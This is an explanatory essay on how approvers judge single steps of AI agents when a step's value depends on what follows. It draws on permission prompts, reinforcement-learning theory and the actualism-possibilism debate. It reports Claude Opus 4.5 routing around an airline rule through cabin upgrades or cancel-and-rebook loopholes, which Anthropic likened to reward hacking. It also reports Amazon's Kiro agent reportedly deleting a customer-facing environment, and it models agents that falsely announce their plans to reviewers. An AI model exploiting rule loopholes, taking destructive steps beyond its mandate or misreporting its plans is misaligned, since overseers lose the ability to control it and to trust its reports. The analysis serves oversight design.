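# Judging a single AI action whose value depends on what the agent intends to do next

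## Why can a single step of an AI agent's work be hard to judge?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent like Claude Code, the programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can read a user's files, run commands and make changes while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. Anthropic explains to developers building their own agents that the model works in a loop, in which it evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together in practice.

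Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents ask before they act. A typical Claude Code permission prompt, reproduced in Anthropic's documentation, shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), a notice that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes to all later commands of the same form, let a program do further reviewing, or say no. If the user adds a comment when refusing, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working, but a refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn.

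This is enough information to judge a test run, but the sensible answer for other commands depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the prompt has no separate place to describe that.

A *step* is one action by the agent, after which the environment responds or someone can intervene. The *approver* is the person or program that allows, refuses or scores a step. Programs now do much of this work. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic. As of late 2026, this mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The *continuation* is the series of steps that follow the one being judged, and a *declared plan* is the continuation that the agent says it intends. The actual continuation can differ from the declared plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent writes out what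 it proposes to do and, in most sessions, cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves. The user is approving a declared plan, which the agent may not follow.

A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to choose its next step in each situation. It covers more than a plan because it also determines what the agent will do in situations the plan doesn't mention, such as when a command fails halfway.

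### Steps that look bad or pointless alone

Deletion is the obvious case. Programming tools write their output into a build folder, which developers routinely clear so that stale files don't get mixed into the next version. The command `find build -type f -delete` deletes every file in that folder. In Claude Code, a user's general permission for `find` does not extend to a `find` that deletes, and Anthropic uses this very command to illustrate how a user can approve one exact wording in advance. Judged only by its immediate effect, the command destroys a working copy of the program and puts nothing in its place.

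Deleting the files is harmless because they came from source code that still exists and the agent is about to generate them again. An approver can check that the source code exists. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar with uncommitted work, meaning changes that are not yet in the project's version history. According to Anthropic, before a command that would discard such work, the program looks for it and shows the reviewing model what it found. But an approver cannot inspect a rebuild that has not happened yet, and has to rely on a forecast or on the agent's word.

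Money gives a slightly different case. Suppose an agent looks after a traveller's booking and finds the same trip for 180 dollars less. The airline will refund the old ticket minus a 50-dollar cancellation fee. If the agent cancels and rebooks, the traveller ends up 130 dollars better off. Just after the cancellation, though, the traveller is 50 dollars poorer and has no seat. A rebuild restores the deleted files, whereas the fee is gone for good, and the plan succeeds only because a later gain outweighs it. The cheap fare may also sell out between the two steps. An approver therefore has to set a certain loss against a probable gain, which takes a calculation over the whole sequence. (The order of the steps is open to question as well: an agent could book the new ticket first, provided the traveller can pay for both at once.)

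Other steps are harmless but look useless. In *Red/green TDD*, the software developer Simon Willison recommends that coding agents write an automated test before they write the feature it tests, run the test, and confirm that it fails. The agent should then write the feature and keep working until the test passes. The initial failure matters because a test that passes before the feature exists cannot show that the feature works. Willison recommends this process because agents may otherwise write code that does not work or is never used.

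An approver who sees only the first half of that procedure sees that the agent has added a failing test and that the software can do nothing new. A program that scored the agent by the share of tests passing would record a decline. Yet the failed run has produced information, and a later pass will be meaningful only because of it. Much of the reading and searching at the start of a task likewise produces information without changing what the software can do. Anthropic advises users to separate research and planning from implementation when a change touches several files or the approach is uncertain, and to skip the plan when they could describe the change in one sentence. Preparation can therefore also be a waste of time, and an approver who sees only the preparatory step will struggle to tell whether it is useful.

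### Acceptable steps with a disputed result

In the cases so far, a step that looks poor is part of a good plan. It also happens that every step looks acceptable but people object to the combination. A well-documented example comes from τ2-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which a model serves simulated customers under a company's written rules. In the airline part, the rules forbid changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the model is supposed to refuse such requests.

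Claude Opus 4.5 often did not refuse. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, includes part of the model's reasoning. The model noted that basic economy flights cannot be changed. It then found a clause that allows any reservation, including basic economy, to be moved to another cabin. Tickets in the other cabins allow flight changes, so the agent could upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, at some extra cost to the customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

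Anthropic judged the episode differently in two documents. In the announcement, it called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" but conceded that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not want. In the *System Card* (2025), its longer technical account of the same model, Anthropic classed the behaviour as exploiting a loophole and saw a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model also found a second route, cancelling the booking and making a new one, which it reasoned was not a "modification". It did not need to be told to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during training. Anthropic thought the behaviour was driven by empathy for the simulated customers, one of whom had to travel at another time after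 a death in the family.

The right verdict depends on whether the passenger keeps the upgrade. If the passenger pays the difference and keeps the better ticket, the airline has arguably sold the flexibility at its normal price. But according to the system card, the model could also move the passenger back down afterwards. The passenger would then hold a basic economy ticket with different flights, which the rule was meant to prevent. The first step is the same in both cases. An approver who checked each request against the airline's rules would see a permitted cabin change, a permitted flight change and perhaps another permitted cabin change, and would have no grounds to refuse any of them.

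The loopholes made the test unreliable. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks for these and other errors in set-up and grading, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Older Claude models also gained, so the loopholes explain only part of the rise, and how much is unknown. The behaviour went away once the rules stated that they were meant to prevent any path to a modification. Anthropic therefore advises companies to write rules against outcomes when the outcome is what worries them. This helps an agent that reads the rules and knows its own plan, but it makes a step-by-step approver's work harder. A passenger may want a cabin upgrade as a way to change the booking or just to get a better seat, and the approver can't apply "no change by any route" without knowing which.

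### The Amazon Kiro incident

A December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows how much can depend on a destructive step. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report on the incident, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to them, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers followed.

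Amazon publicly rejected this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before any action, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

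Part of the dispute is about other incidents. The newspaper reported a second one, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS entirely false. In an update to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson said the event happened elsewhere within Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the documents were for. That reference was to a run of incidents, so it settles little about the one discussed here.

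The two accounts of the December event are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon described why nothing stopped it. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use, so a missing approver is part of both accounts.

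Deleting an environment and recreating it resembles clearing a build folder, and in a test system it might be a good repair. Amazon did not explain in its statement whether the recreation failed, ran slowly or was a mistake from the start. To judge the deletion beforehand, a reviewer would have needed to know how long the service would be missing and whether the agent could reliably bring it back. The reviewer could not have learned either from the word "delete", and "delete and recreate" would have helped only if the forecast was sound.

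### What counts as one step

The task itself doesn't determine whether "delete and recreate" is one action or two, so someone has to decide. On a command line, an agent can join several commands with symbols such as `&&` or `;` and submit them as a single request. For example, `rm -rf build && npm run build` deletes the build folder and then rebuilds it. If the agent submits the commands separately, the approver sees an alarming deletion, then a routine build. If it submits them together, the approver can see that the agent plans to rebuild the folder, but can't stop the agent between the two steps, and if the build fails, the folder is already gone.

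When an agent joins several commands into one, Claude Code shows the user a single request but checks each part against the user's standing permissions. According to Anthropic, the whole command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. If the user has set a rule to ask before `git clean`, which removes files, the rule still applies when that command follows a harmless one. This prevents an agent from getting a forbidden command through by joining it to a permitted one.

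Checking the parts separately has the same weakness as in the airline case, and the designers have added rules by hand for a few specific combinations. Moving into another folder with `cd` is usually harmless, and so are the read-only forms of `git`. But `git` can automatically run small programs, called hooks, that it finds in the folder where it starts. Moving to a new folder and then calling `git` can therefore run code that nobody has looked at, so Claude Code asks about this pair even when it would allow each command alone. Someone had to foresee that combination to write the rule, and no list of rules will cover every dangerous combination.

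Reviewers can also judge units larger than a single step. In Anthropic's Code Mode, the agent writes a script. Under auto mode, the reviewing model checks that script once before it runs and does not review each tool call inside it separately. With plan mode, a user can approve an entire declared plan and then let the agent carry it out under automatic review. The choice of unit can change the verdict even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the airline agent had submitted "move this basic economy passenger to another flight, by way of an upgrade" as one request, any approver with the rules at hand would at least have noticed that it raised a question.

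### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can refuse a step that looks bad but belongs to a good plan, leaving the traveller with the more expensive ticket or the developer with the stale build. Approvers can also allow a harmless-looking step in a bad plan. For example, a clerk might approve the cabin upgrade and learn only later what it was for.

An agent may run the same deletion command whether or not it plans to rebuild what it deletes. An approver who sees only the command and applies a fixed standard must give the same answer in both cases, however strict or lenient the standard is. A ban on deletions blocks clean rebuilds along with careless deletions, and blanket permission allows both. To treat the two cases differently, the approver needs some evidence of what the agent will do next.

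## How is the value of a step calculated from what follows it?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical scores, has a standard way to value a step whose benefit comes later. Each step earns a *reward*, a number for its immediate effect, which is negative if that effect is bad. The agent tries to earn the largest total reward over the whole task, so a step with a negative reward can be the right one if it leads to enough reward later.

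A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The *state value*, V^π(s), is the total reward to expect from state s onwards if the agent follows policy π. The *action value*, Q^π(s, a), is the total to expect if the agent first takes step a, which π might never have chosen, and follows π after that. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as measuring whether a step is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour.

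The action value has a part that an approver can see now and a part that is a forecast. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the states that might come next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The examples below set it to 1, since a rebuild is worth about the same whether it finishes now or in two minutes.

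The immediate reward is the same whoever takes the step, but the second term depends on π because the value of the next state depends on what the agent does there. The same step can therefore have different action values under different continuations, and the value of deleting the build folder is undefined until someone specifies what the agent does next.

### Deleting a build folder, in numbers

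Suppose that leaving the old build alone is worth 0. Deleting it costs 40, because the team loses a working copy of the program. A completed rebuild returns 50, which makes up for the 40 and adds 10 for having a clean, current version. Let p be the *completion probability*, the chance that the agent will successfully carry out the steps that make this one worthwhile. The empty folder is then worth 50p, and

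Q(delete) = −40 + 50p.

The deletion is worth 10 if the agent always rebuilds successfully and −40 if it never does. Deleting the folder is better than leaving it alone only if p, the probability of a successful rebuild, is above 0.8. An agent that completes three rebuilds in four therefore loses 2.5 per deletion on average.

The rebuild requires several things to happen, and p is the product of their probabilities. If the agent attempts the rebuild 95% of the time and 90% of attempts succeed, p is 0.855 and the deletion is worth 2.75. Any later obstacle, including a refusal by the approver, lowers p further.

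Under *myopic approval*, the approver counts only the immediate effect, scores the deletion at −40 whatever p is, and always refuses. Under *non-myopic approval*, the approver also counts a forecast of what the step leads to, here 50p. The second approver can make better decisions but can also make a new kind of mistake by getting p wrong.

In this example, the advantage of deletion depends on how often the agent's policy chooses it. If p = 0.9, deletion is worth 5. If the policy is to delete half the time and leave the folder alone otherwise, the state value is 2.5 and deletion has an advantage of 2.5. If the policy is always to delete, the state value is 5 and the advantage is 0. Deletion is equally useful in both cases, so an advantage of zero means only that the step is as good as what the agent would have done anyway.

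### Why a backup makes the decision easier

Now suppose the agent copies the build folder somewhere safe before deleting it. If the rebuild fails, someone restores the copy, and the whole episode costs 2 in lost time. Success still brings a net gain of 10, so the deletion is worth

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2,

which is positive for any p above 1/6. The approver can allow the deletion even if the rebuild will probably fail.

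Both thresholds come from one formula. Let G be the net gain if the plan succeeds and L the net loss if it fails, each compared with doing nothing. The step is worth taking when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

Without a backup this gives 40/50, or 0.8, and with one it gives 2/12, or 1/6. Decision theorists have long used the same rule. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) derives it for a decision maker, such as a doctor, who must act without knowing whether a hypothesis is true. The threshold is C/(C + B), where C is the cost of acting if the hypothesis is false and B is the benefit of acting if it is true. For an approver, the hypothesis is that the agent will finish the job.

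The formula also applies to the traveller's rebooking, with its 50-dollar fee and net gain of 130 dollars. If the cheap fare sells out but the old ticket is still on sale at its old price, the traveller loses only the fee, and the threshold is 50/180, about 0.28. If the only seat left costs 300 dollars more than the old ticket, the loss is 350 dollars and the threshold rises to about 0.73. Whoever approves the cancellation should therefore check the price of the fallback as well as the new fare.

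A low threshold reduces what the approver has to know. With a threshold of 0.8, the approver must tell a 75% chance of completion from an 85% chance, and few people can forecast an agent's behaviour that finely. With a threshold of 1/6, it is enough to rule out that the rebuild is very unlikely. If failure costs nothing at all, the approver needs no forecast. A backup also replaces part of a question about the future with one about the present, since an approver can check that the copy exists before allowing the deletion. (Whether the copy will restore properly is still a forecast, though usually an easier one.)

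If making the backup reduces the value of either outcome by c, the gain falls to 10 − c and the loss rises to 2 + c, so the threshold becomes (2 + c)/12. Even with c = 3, the threshold is about 0.42, well below the original 0.8. The backup prevents 38 of the loss when the rebuild fails, so it is worth making if 38(1 − p) is greater than c. With c = 3, an agent with a 99% completion rate should skip the backup, and one with a 90% rate should make it.

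### What it is worth to know the plan

So far the approver has known only the probability that the agent will rebuild. Suppose instead that the agent has already decided, and there is no backup. In 70% of cases it will certainly rebuild, and in the other 30% it certainly will not. An approver who cannot tell the cases apart uses p = 0.7, calculates that deletion is worth −5, and always refuses, which yields 0. If the approver learns the plan first, they can allow the deletion in the 70% of cases where it gains 10 and refuse it in the rest, for an average of 7.

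Knowing the plan is therefore worth 7 per request. Heckerman and colleagues define this *value of information* as the most a decision maker would pay to make an observation before acting. Reading and checking the agent's plan is worthwhile if the approver values the time and attention it takes at less than 7.

Knowing the plan helps the approver only if the 30% comes from differences in the agent's plans. If the agent always tries to rebuild and 30% of builds fail by chance, the uninformed calculation is identical, but the approver learns nothing from the plan because it is the same every time. Information about the build system might help instead.

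Knowing in advance whether the rebuild will succeed is worth pG to an approver who would otherwise refuse, because it recovers the gains that refusal gives up. It is worth (1 − p)L to an approver who would otherwise allow the step, because it avoids the losses. The two amounts are equal at the threshold, where allowing and refusing have the same expected value. Without a backup, the threshold is p = 0.8 and the knowledge is worth 8, but at p = 0.99 it is worth only 0.4. A backup also sharply reduces the value of this knowledge. At p = 0.7, an approver with a backup can allow every deletion and gain 6.4 on average, so full knowledge of the plan adds only 0.6. Having either a backup or knowledge of the plan therefore reduces the need for the other.

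An unreliable report of the agent's plan is worth less than knowing the plan. Suppose the agent announces a rebuild whenever it will do one, but also in half of the cases where it won't. An approver who trusts the announcement gains 10 in 70% of cases and loses 40 in 15%, for an average of 1, compared with 7 if the announcements were always accurate. If the agent falsely announces a rebuild in more than 7/12 of the cases without one, trusting the announcements is worse than refusing everything. An announcement then still raises the probability of a rebuild, but not above 0.8, so it can't change the decision. As Heckerman and colleagues point out, an observation has no value if the decision would be the same whatever its result.

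### Steps that are worthless one at a time

Agents spend much of their time gathering information, and valuing each of these steps separately can give badly wrong results. Suppose an agent has to find out whether the library version installed on a server matches the version a program expects. One file records the installed version and another records the expected version. After reading only one of the files, the agent is no closer to knowing whether the versions match.

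A simplified version has two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether they match, and loses 0.1 each time it looks at a bit.

| Plan | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of looking | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look at one bit, then guess | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Look at both bits | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

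After one look, the agent knows one bit, but the other is still equally likely to match it or not. An approver who assumes the agent will answer straight after the first look values that look at 0.4, less than the 0.5 from guessing, and refuses it. If the approver assumes a second look will follow, the first look is worth 0.8.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses the same pair of bits to show that information does not always have diminishing returns. Normally, an observation helps less the more the observer already knows. Here, observing the first bit removes none of the uncertainty about whether the two match, and observing the second removes all of it.

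Many automated systems choose tests one at a time. Heckerman and colleagues described medical programs that decide which test a patient should have next. Such a program typically calculated each test's value as if the doctor would act immediately after seeing that one result. If the best test was worth more than its cost, the program recommended it and then repeated the calculation. They noted that this procedure is inconsistent, because it assumes that no second test will follow and then considers one. It can also stop too soon, when no single test is worth its cost but some pair of tests is.

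A test can carry information and still be useless on its own. In the example of the deletion without a backup, suppose the approver starts with p = 0.5 and has two independent checks available. Each gives a favourable result 75% of the time if the rebuild will succeed and 25% of the time if it won't. One favourable result raises p to 0.75, still below 0.8, so the approver refuses whatever a single check finds. Two favourable results raise p to 0.9, and the approver allows the deletion. The pair of checks is worth about 1.56 on average, while either one alone is worth nothing. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information can lack diminishing returns even in simple models of this kind. They explain that people may need several observations to "convince" themselves to change a decision.

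There are usually too many possible sequences of tests to consider them all. Ten tests, for example, can be put in more than 3.6 million orders. Heckerman and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, which first checks whether any single test is worth its cost. If none is, the method ranks the tests from best to worst and values the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the decision maker performs the first test and repeats the calculation. For the two bits, each look has a net value of −0.1, but the pair has a net value of 0.3, so the method correctly recommends the first look.

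Judging tests one at a time can work well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry, in which this shortcut did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. Krause and Guestrin identify conditions under which repeatedly choosing the single most informative observation is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible reduction in uncertainty. The guarantee holds, for example, for sensors whose errors are unrelated, such as several thermometers in one building. Each thermometer reading is informative by itself, whereas the two bits are informative only in combination. An agent's early work on a task can be of either kind. Reading one more test log is probably like reading another thermometer, but comparing a configuration with the code that uses it requires reading both.

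### Building the forecast into each step's score

If each step's score already allowed for what comes later, an approver might be able to compare single steps safely. Simply adding bonuses for apparent progress is a risky way to produce such a score. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

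Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer first assigns each state a *potential*, Φ(s), which is an estimate of how good it is to be there. Every step then earns, on top of its ordinary reward, the change in potential that it brings about:

shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *potential-based reward shaping*, an agent receives a bonus for moving from a poor state to a good one and loses the bonus if it moves back.

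When the bonuses along a path are added up, the potential of each intermediate state cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state has potential 0, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In tasks that never end, discounting makes the last term vanish if the potentials are bounded. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an agent can still earn positive bonuses on single moves around a loop, but no policy can raise its overall total by looping.

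Suppose an agent deletes the build folder and then completes the rebuild with probability 0.9. The empty folder is worth 45 and the starting state is worth 5. The scores below use these values as potentials, with a potential of 0 for every state in which the task is over.

| Step | Ordinary reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old build alone | 0 | 0 − 5 | −5 |
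| Delete the build | −40 | 45 − 5 | 0 |
| Rebuild succeeds | 50 | 0 − 45 | 5 |
| Rebuild fails | 0 | 0 − 45 | −45 |

Deletion now scores higher than leaving the folder alone, even though it immediately loses 40. An approver who compares only these two scores will make the right choice. Every total has fallen by 5: a successful plan earns 5 instead of 10, a failed one −45 instead of −40, and doing nothing −5 instead of 0.

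The scores for leaving and deleting are also the advantages of those steps under the agent's policy. Schulman and colleagues show that whenever the potential is the true state value for a policy, the shaped reward of a step equals its advantage, on average over what the environment does next. If the potential is the state value under the best possible policy, the best step in every state scores 0 on average and any worse step scores less. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) builds on this case and quotes a remark by Ng and colleagues that the agent would then have only the non-zero action values left to learn.

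The result of Ng and colleagues holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one, as long as the agent maximises its total. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potentials from an AI model that interprets images, relies on this property. But a wrong potential can mislead an approver who looks at one step at a time. Suppose someone values the empty folder at 20 when it should be 45. Deletion then scores −25, against −5 for leaving the folder alone, so the approver refuses. A learning agent that adds up the whole sequence would still prefer to delete, because the later rebuild earns a larger bonus that makes up the difference.

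Cheng and colleagues illustrate both sides of this in a small simulated world, a row of ten positions. A small reward lies close by on the left, while the best route goes right and crosses a step that costs 0.2. They point out that an agent with perfect state values could act myopically and still behave optimally. They then shortened the agent's horizon by halving its discount factor and gave it imperfect value estimates to compensate. The agent failed to find the best route when the estimates came from a short-sighted policy, but succeeded when they came from a policy that moved at random. The random policy earned even less from the starting position, but its values rose and fell along the row in much the same way as the true ones. An estimate can therefore be good enough for comparing steps if it gets the differences between states roughly right, even if the values themselves are far too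 high or too low.

Ng and colleagues proved that any other form of bonus, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the task. A nonzero potential in a final state can have the same effect. If a designer gave the old, untouched build a potential of 10 at the end of the task, leaving it alone would score 0 + 10 − 5 = 5 and beat the deletion, whose average total is 0. According to Bahrpeyma, the standard way to prevent this is to set the potential of every final state to zero, and a designer who uses learned potentials has to impose this condition explicitly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn faster. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably changed how well shaping worked for neural networks.

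Shaping still requires a forecast, because the potential is itself a forecast. The potential of 45 for an empty folder assumes that the agent completes nine rebuilds in ten. If the agent never rebuilds, the same table still gives its deletion a score of 0, and the agent receives the −45 only when it stops work. This delay is tolerable in training, because the agent can learn from the bad total and behave differently next time. But an approver using the table will already have allowed the deletion by then, so the potential has to be based from the start on a correct forecast of what that agent will do next.

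## Should a step be judged by what the agent could do next or by what it will do?

Suppose the agent in the build-folder example completes only half of its rebuilds. Deleting the folder is then worth −15 and leaving it alone is worth 0, so an approver who forecasts correctly will refuse the deletion. But the agent may be able to finish every rebuild, and if it did, the deletion would be worth 10. The approver refuses a good plan only because the agent is not likely enough to carry it out.

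Moral philosophers have argued about choices of this kind since the 1970s. *Possibilists* judge an act by the best continuation the person could carry out, while *actualists* judge it by the continuation that would in fact follow.

The dispute grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), illustrate the argument with a teacher who ought to open the window and shut the classroom door. If he ought to do both, he presumably ought to do each. But if people ought to do an act only when it produces more good than any alternative, each act must do more good than the other, which is impossible. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal tried to remove the contradiction by giving each act its own time, so that each is the best thing to do at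 that time. Harold Zellner answered with a lecturer who would skip his class even if he travelled to campus. Travelling and then teaching is the best pair of acts open to him, yet travelling is a bad first act because he would then skip the class.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) published the standard example in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter used a version of it in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). A graduate student is about to give a job talk and needs comments on the paper. Professor Procrastinate could agree to write them and then do so, but if she agrees, she will never write them.

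| | Professor Procrastinate | The build folder |
|---|---|---|
| Best | She agrees and reviews the paper; the student gets a first-rate job offer | Delete and rebuild: 10 |
| Second best | She declines; the student gets mediocre comments elsewhere and a second-rate offer | Leave the folder alone: 0 |
| Worst | She agrees and does not review it; the student gets no offer | Delete and never rebuild: −40 |

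Possibilists hold that she ought to agree. On their definition, a person ought to do an act exactly when it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Actualists hold that she ought to decline. On the simplest version of their definition, a person ought to do an act exactly when she can do it and things would go better if she did it than if she did anything else at that time.

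Both sides accept that Procrastinate can write the comments. They disagree about whether "agree and review" should count as one of her options when she answers the student, given that she won't follow through.

### Objections to both views

A person who acts on a possibilist duty can bring about the worst of the available outcomes. Cohen and Timmerman give an example in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice can attend her former partner's wedding and stay sober, which is worth 20, or stay away and work on a paper, which is worth 15. But if she attends, she will drink and spoil the day, which is worth −20. Possibilists say that she ought to accept the invitation because she could stay sober. They have to say the same even if she would drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians.

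Possibilists reply that Alice has an unconditional duty to accept and stay sober, but also a conditional duty to decline, given that she would drink. Likewise, the agent ought to delete the folder and rebuild it, but if it is not going to rebuild it, it ought to leave the folder alone. This gives sensible guidance, but only by relying on a forecast of what the agent will do, which possibilists had excluded. Cohen and Timmerman think the reply makes the view more palatable without removing the difficulty.

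Actualists face the opposite complaint, that they let people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student only because she is unreliable. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but because he won't, actualists have to say he ought to kill one person today.

Timmerman and Philip Swenson showed in 2019 that possibilists can also be too lenient. In their example, Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give only if he reads. Both evenings belong to a best possible series of acts, so possibilists must permit the games. Similarly, before an AI agent deletes anything, it might write itself a reminder to rebuild. Possibilists would consider the reminder optional because the agent could rebuild without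 it, while actualists would recommend it if it made the rebuild more likely.

Simple actualism also produces duties that nobody can fulfil together. Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining turns out better than agreeing. Yet "agree and review", taken as one option, is better than declining, so she ought to do that too. Jackson and Pargetter accept both conclusions. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they write that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". They deny that Procrastinate is trapped, because if she did agree and write the review, it would be false that she was going to fail, and she would never have had a duty to decline. Their view means rejecting a rule that most people would accept without thinking, that anyone who ought to do A and B ought to do A.

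That result seems less troubling when the judge is an approver, who can sensibly allow `rm -rf build && npm run build` as one request and refuse `rm -rf build` when the same agent submits it alone. Joining the commands changes more than the plan's description, because the agent can no longer abandon the plan after the first command succeeds. But even without that difference, whether the plan should go ahead and whether the step should go ahead are separate questions that can have different answers.

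### The friend who gives advice

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree, and the friend knows that she would almost certainly never write the comments. It seems clear that the friend ought to tell her to decline. Actualists take this to support their view, arguing that if "decline" is the right advice, then she ought to decline.

Erik Carlson and Fred Feldman agree that the friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, but they deny that it follows that she ought to decline. The friend, like Procrastinate, ought to do the best he can. He cannot get the review written, because by assumption Procrastinate will not write it whatever he says. The best he can do is get her to decline, so that the student gets a second-rate job rather than none. He therefore ought to tell her to decline, even though on the possibilist view that is not what she ought to do. Feldman says that a good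 adviser must sometimes give false advice. He imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, no adult should tell him to turn right, but he still ought to do so.

An approver is in the same position as the friend. The approver will not carry out the rebuild and, without a way to influence the agent, can only choose whether to allow the deletion, taking the agent's later behaviour as a given. At p = 0.5, allowing the deletion is worth −15 and refusing it is worth 0, so a possibilist approver, who does the best that an approver can do, will refuse, as an actualist would. The approver does not have to know which theory is right about the agent to make this decision.

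The theories still differ about where the fault lies. A possibilist would blame the refusal on the agent's expected failure to rebuild and find nothing wrong with the deletion. An actualist would say this agent should not have asked to delete the folder. The difference can affect the comment an approver writes when refusing, which matters in a system like Claude Code, where the agent receives that comment as the reason. An agent that reads "don't delete build folders" may give up clean builds altogether, while one that reads "I'm refusing because your last rebuilds were never finished" learns what to fix.

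The friend's reasoning also depends on what happens if Procrastinate takes the advice. Critics of Jackson and Pargetter make this objection using the example of a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. He would kill if he did not gamble, so gambling looks like a duty when compared with "not gambling", even though going to work is better than either. Philosophers call this the *lumping problem*, because it comes from lumping all the alternatives together. An approver who answers only yes or no has the same problem. The value of 0 for a refusal assumes that the agent then leaves the old build alone. If the agent would build on top of the stale files and cause 20 of damage, refusing is worth −20 and approving the deletion is less bad. It may be better to refuse and tell the agent what to do instead.

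### When the approver can change what follows

Feldman's argument works only if nothing the adviser says will get the review written. Many approvers have more influence than that. Suppose the approver allows the deletion on condition that a script starts the rebuild automatically, and this raises the completion probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The deletion is then worth 5. Allowing it on that condition is now the best of the approver's own options, so possibilists and actualists should again agree. The condition is worth imposing if doing so reduces that value by less than 5. A weaker condition that left the probability below the threshold of 0.8 would not be enough.

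People use similar devices on themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who keeps failing to save for retirement and so either joins a scheme that penalises withdrawals or promises a friend to save. Homer's Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Influencing the agent's plan can be worth more than knowing it in advance. If the agent has decided against rebuilding in half of all cases, knowing which cases those are is worth 5 per request. Making sure the agent always rebuilds successfully is worth 10, because it turns the bad cases into good ones.

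The murderer's case changes in the same way. Actualists have to weigh one killing against ten only because nobody in the example can prevent the ten. An approver who reviews every step can refuse a harmful step today and a worse one tomorrow, so it would be a mistake to allow the first in order to avoid the second.

### What a present intention can secure

The reason Procrastinate would fail matters. She might agree to write the comments while already intending not to, even though she would write them if she decided now to do so. Or she might put the job off no matter what she decided now. Simple actualism excuses her in both cases.

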